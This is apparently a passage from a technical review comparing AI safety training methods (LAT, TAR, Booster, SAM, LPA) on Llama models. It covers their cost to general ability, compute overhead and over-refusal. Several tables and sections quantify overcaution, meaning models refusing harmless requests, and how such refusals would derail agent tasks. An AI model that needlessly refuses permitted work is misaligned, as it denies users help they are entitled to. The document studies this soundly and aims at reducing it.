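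With its recommended settings, Booster lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MMLU-Pro score by 14 points. When Hossain and colleagues searched for the settings that best resisted a weak attack, the drop shrank to 8 points. They tested Booster and a simplified TAR on three models, and the search reduced the loss of ability in five of the six cases, even though it selected settings only for safety. Some of the reported damage therefore comes from poorly chosen settings rather than the methods themselves.

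### Refusing harmless requests

A model can keep its knowledge and still become less useful by refusing harmless requests. How serious this looks depends heavily on which requests are used in the test. The table combines four tests of LAT on Llama-3-8B, with results converted to the share of harmless requests that the model answered.

| Harmless requests | Original | With LAT |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-4 in the style of the harmful training requests | 100% | 99.8% |
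| "Clean" score from HarmBench | 99% | 92% |
| Alarming-sounding requests, tested by Chen and colleagues | 90% | 62% |
| OR-Bench-Hard, chosen to look harmful | – | 0.4% |

The first row comes from Sheshadri and colleagues, and the second and fourth from Le and colleagues. The LAT models may not be identical, since Chen and colleagues trained their own. Le and colleagues give no OR-Bench figure for the original Llama-3, but LAT nearly doubled Qwen3-8B's refusals of harmless requests that sound alarming. It probably raised the Llama-3 figure a lot too.

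The number of needless refusals LAT adds depends on who uses the model. If 1% of a person's requests sound alarming, the increase in Chen and colleagues' test would mean about 3 more needless refusals per 1,000 requests. For a security analyst or toxicologist, 20% of requests might sound alarming, and LAT would add 56 needless refusals per 1,000.

### Why two papers disagree about Llama-2

The reports on Llama-2-7B-chat differ much more. Sheshadri and colleagues reported that the original model complied with 97.6% of their harmless requests and the LAT version with 96.2%. Le and colleagues reported a "Clean" score of 0.78 for the original and 0.13 for the LAT version.

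These two measures differ. Sheshadri and colleagues counted a reply as compliance unless it contained a standard refusal phrase, so an evasive or garbled reply could count. Le and colleagues took their score from HarmBench and don't explain how they calculated it. Their measure is evidently stricter, because the original Llama-2 did considerably worse on it than on the compliance test.

But the difference in measures can't explain the whole gap, because the LAT model that Le and colleagues tested also did badly on other benchmarks. It scored 7.7% on GSM8K, compared with 24.4% for the original model, and 1.9 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.3.

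Sheshadri and colleagues describe a better model. They write that their LAT version beat both R2D2 and a model trained with only embedding perturbations on two of three measures of general ability (MMLU, MT-Bench and compliance). Given those two models' scores, it must have scored above 44.8% on MMLU or above 6.2 on MT-Bench. The LAT model in the other paper did neither, scoring 43.8% on MMLU. The two papers report almost identical scores for the original Llama-2 on both benchmarks, so a general difference in how they ran the benchmarks probably doesn't explain the gap between their LAT models.

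The system prompt is a more plausible explanation. For the LAT baseline, Le and colleagues list a long prompt that tells the model to avoid harmful, unethical or dangerous content and to explain itself when a question makes no sense. Such a prompt could lead an already cautious model to refuse ordinary questions. The LAT model lost less than 3 points on MMLU, which usually requires only a choice between answer letters, but its scores collapsed on the tests that require a written reply. This pattern is consistent with refusals, but a model that produces broken text would show it too.

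The groups may also have tested different checkpoints (saved versions of a model). Sheshadri and colleagues averaged results over three training runs, while Le and colleagues don't identify the LAT checkpoint they used. One failed run, or a checkpoint saved too late in training, could explain the collapse. The published information isn't enough to tell whether this or the prompt was responsible.

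The score of 0.13 is therefore weak evidence about LAT in general, especially since the two groups agree on Llama-3's MMLU score. The 96% figure is also weak evidence that LAT leaves a model as helpful as before, because it comes from easy requests and a lenient way of counting refusals.

### The costs side by side

The next table compares each method with the same kind of training without the perturbation, unless the table names another baseline. The figures for SAM, TAR and Booster are gradient counts based on how the methods work, not measured running times.

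| Method | Computing | Ability | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM in unlearning | 1.5 times the gradients of NPO | MMLU 44% → 42% | Zephyr-7B |
| ShaPO, token-level | 1.9 times the training time of DPO | Not reported | Llama-3-8B |
| Zeroth-order refinement | 1.13 times the time of ordinary safety training | General tests unchanged at 66.5% | Llama-3-8B |
| Booster | 3 times the gradients of refusal training | MMLU-Pro down 14 points from the undefended model, or 8 with tuned settings | Llama-3-8B |
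| LAT with embedding perturbations | 9 times the passes of refusal training | MMLU 63.9% → 61.3% | Llama-3-8B |
| LPA | 5–10 minutes, compared with 45–90 for LAT | MMLU 63.0% → 61.4% from the original model | Llama-3-8B |
| TAR, biosecurity | About 81 times the gradients per update of ordinary training | MMLU 67.3% → 54.7% from the undefended model | Llama-3-8B |

Yang and colleagues report neither general ability nor over-refusal for ShaPO, and Liu and colleagues report general ability but not over-refusal. TamperBench measured ability only in defended models with up to 8 billion parameters.

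All the models in the table are small by current standards, and none of these figures measures how much computing the methods would need on a large reasoning model or an agent. The ratios of passes should stay roughly the same in a larger model, but training it would take more hardware. If TAR's memory use grew in proportion to the number of weights, a model with 70 billion parameters would need about 70 GPUs instead of eight.

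For a reasoning model, each step of the inner search may also have to process a long chain of thought. If the texts are 50 times as long, each pass takes at least 50 times as much compute, and LAT would multiply that by nine.

Over-refusal could matter more for agents than for chat models, because one needless refusal can stop a whole task. An agent that wrongly refused 1% of steps, independently of one another, would get through a 50-step task without a refusal only about 61% of the time, although it would score 99% compliance on a test of single questions.
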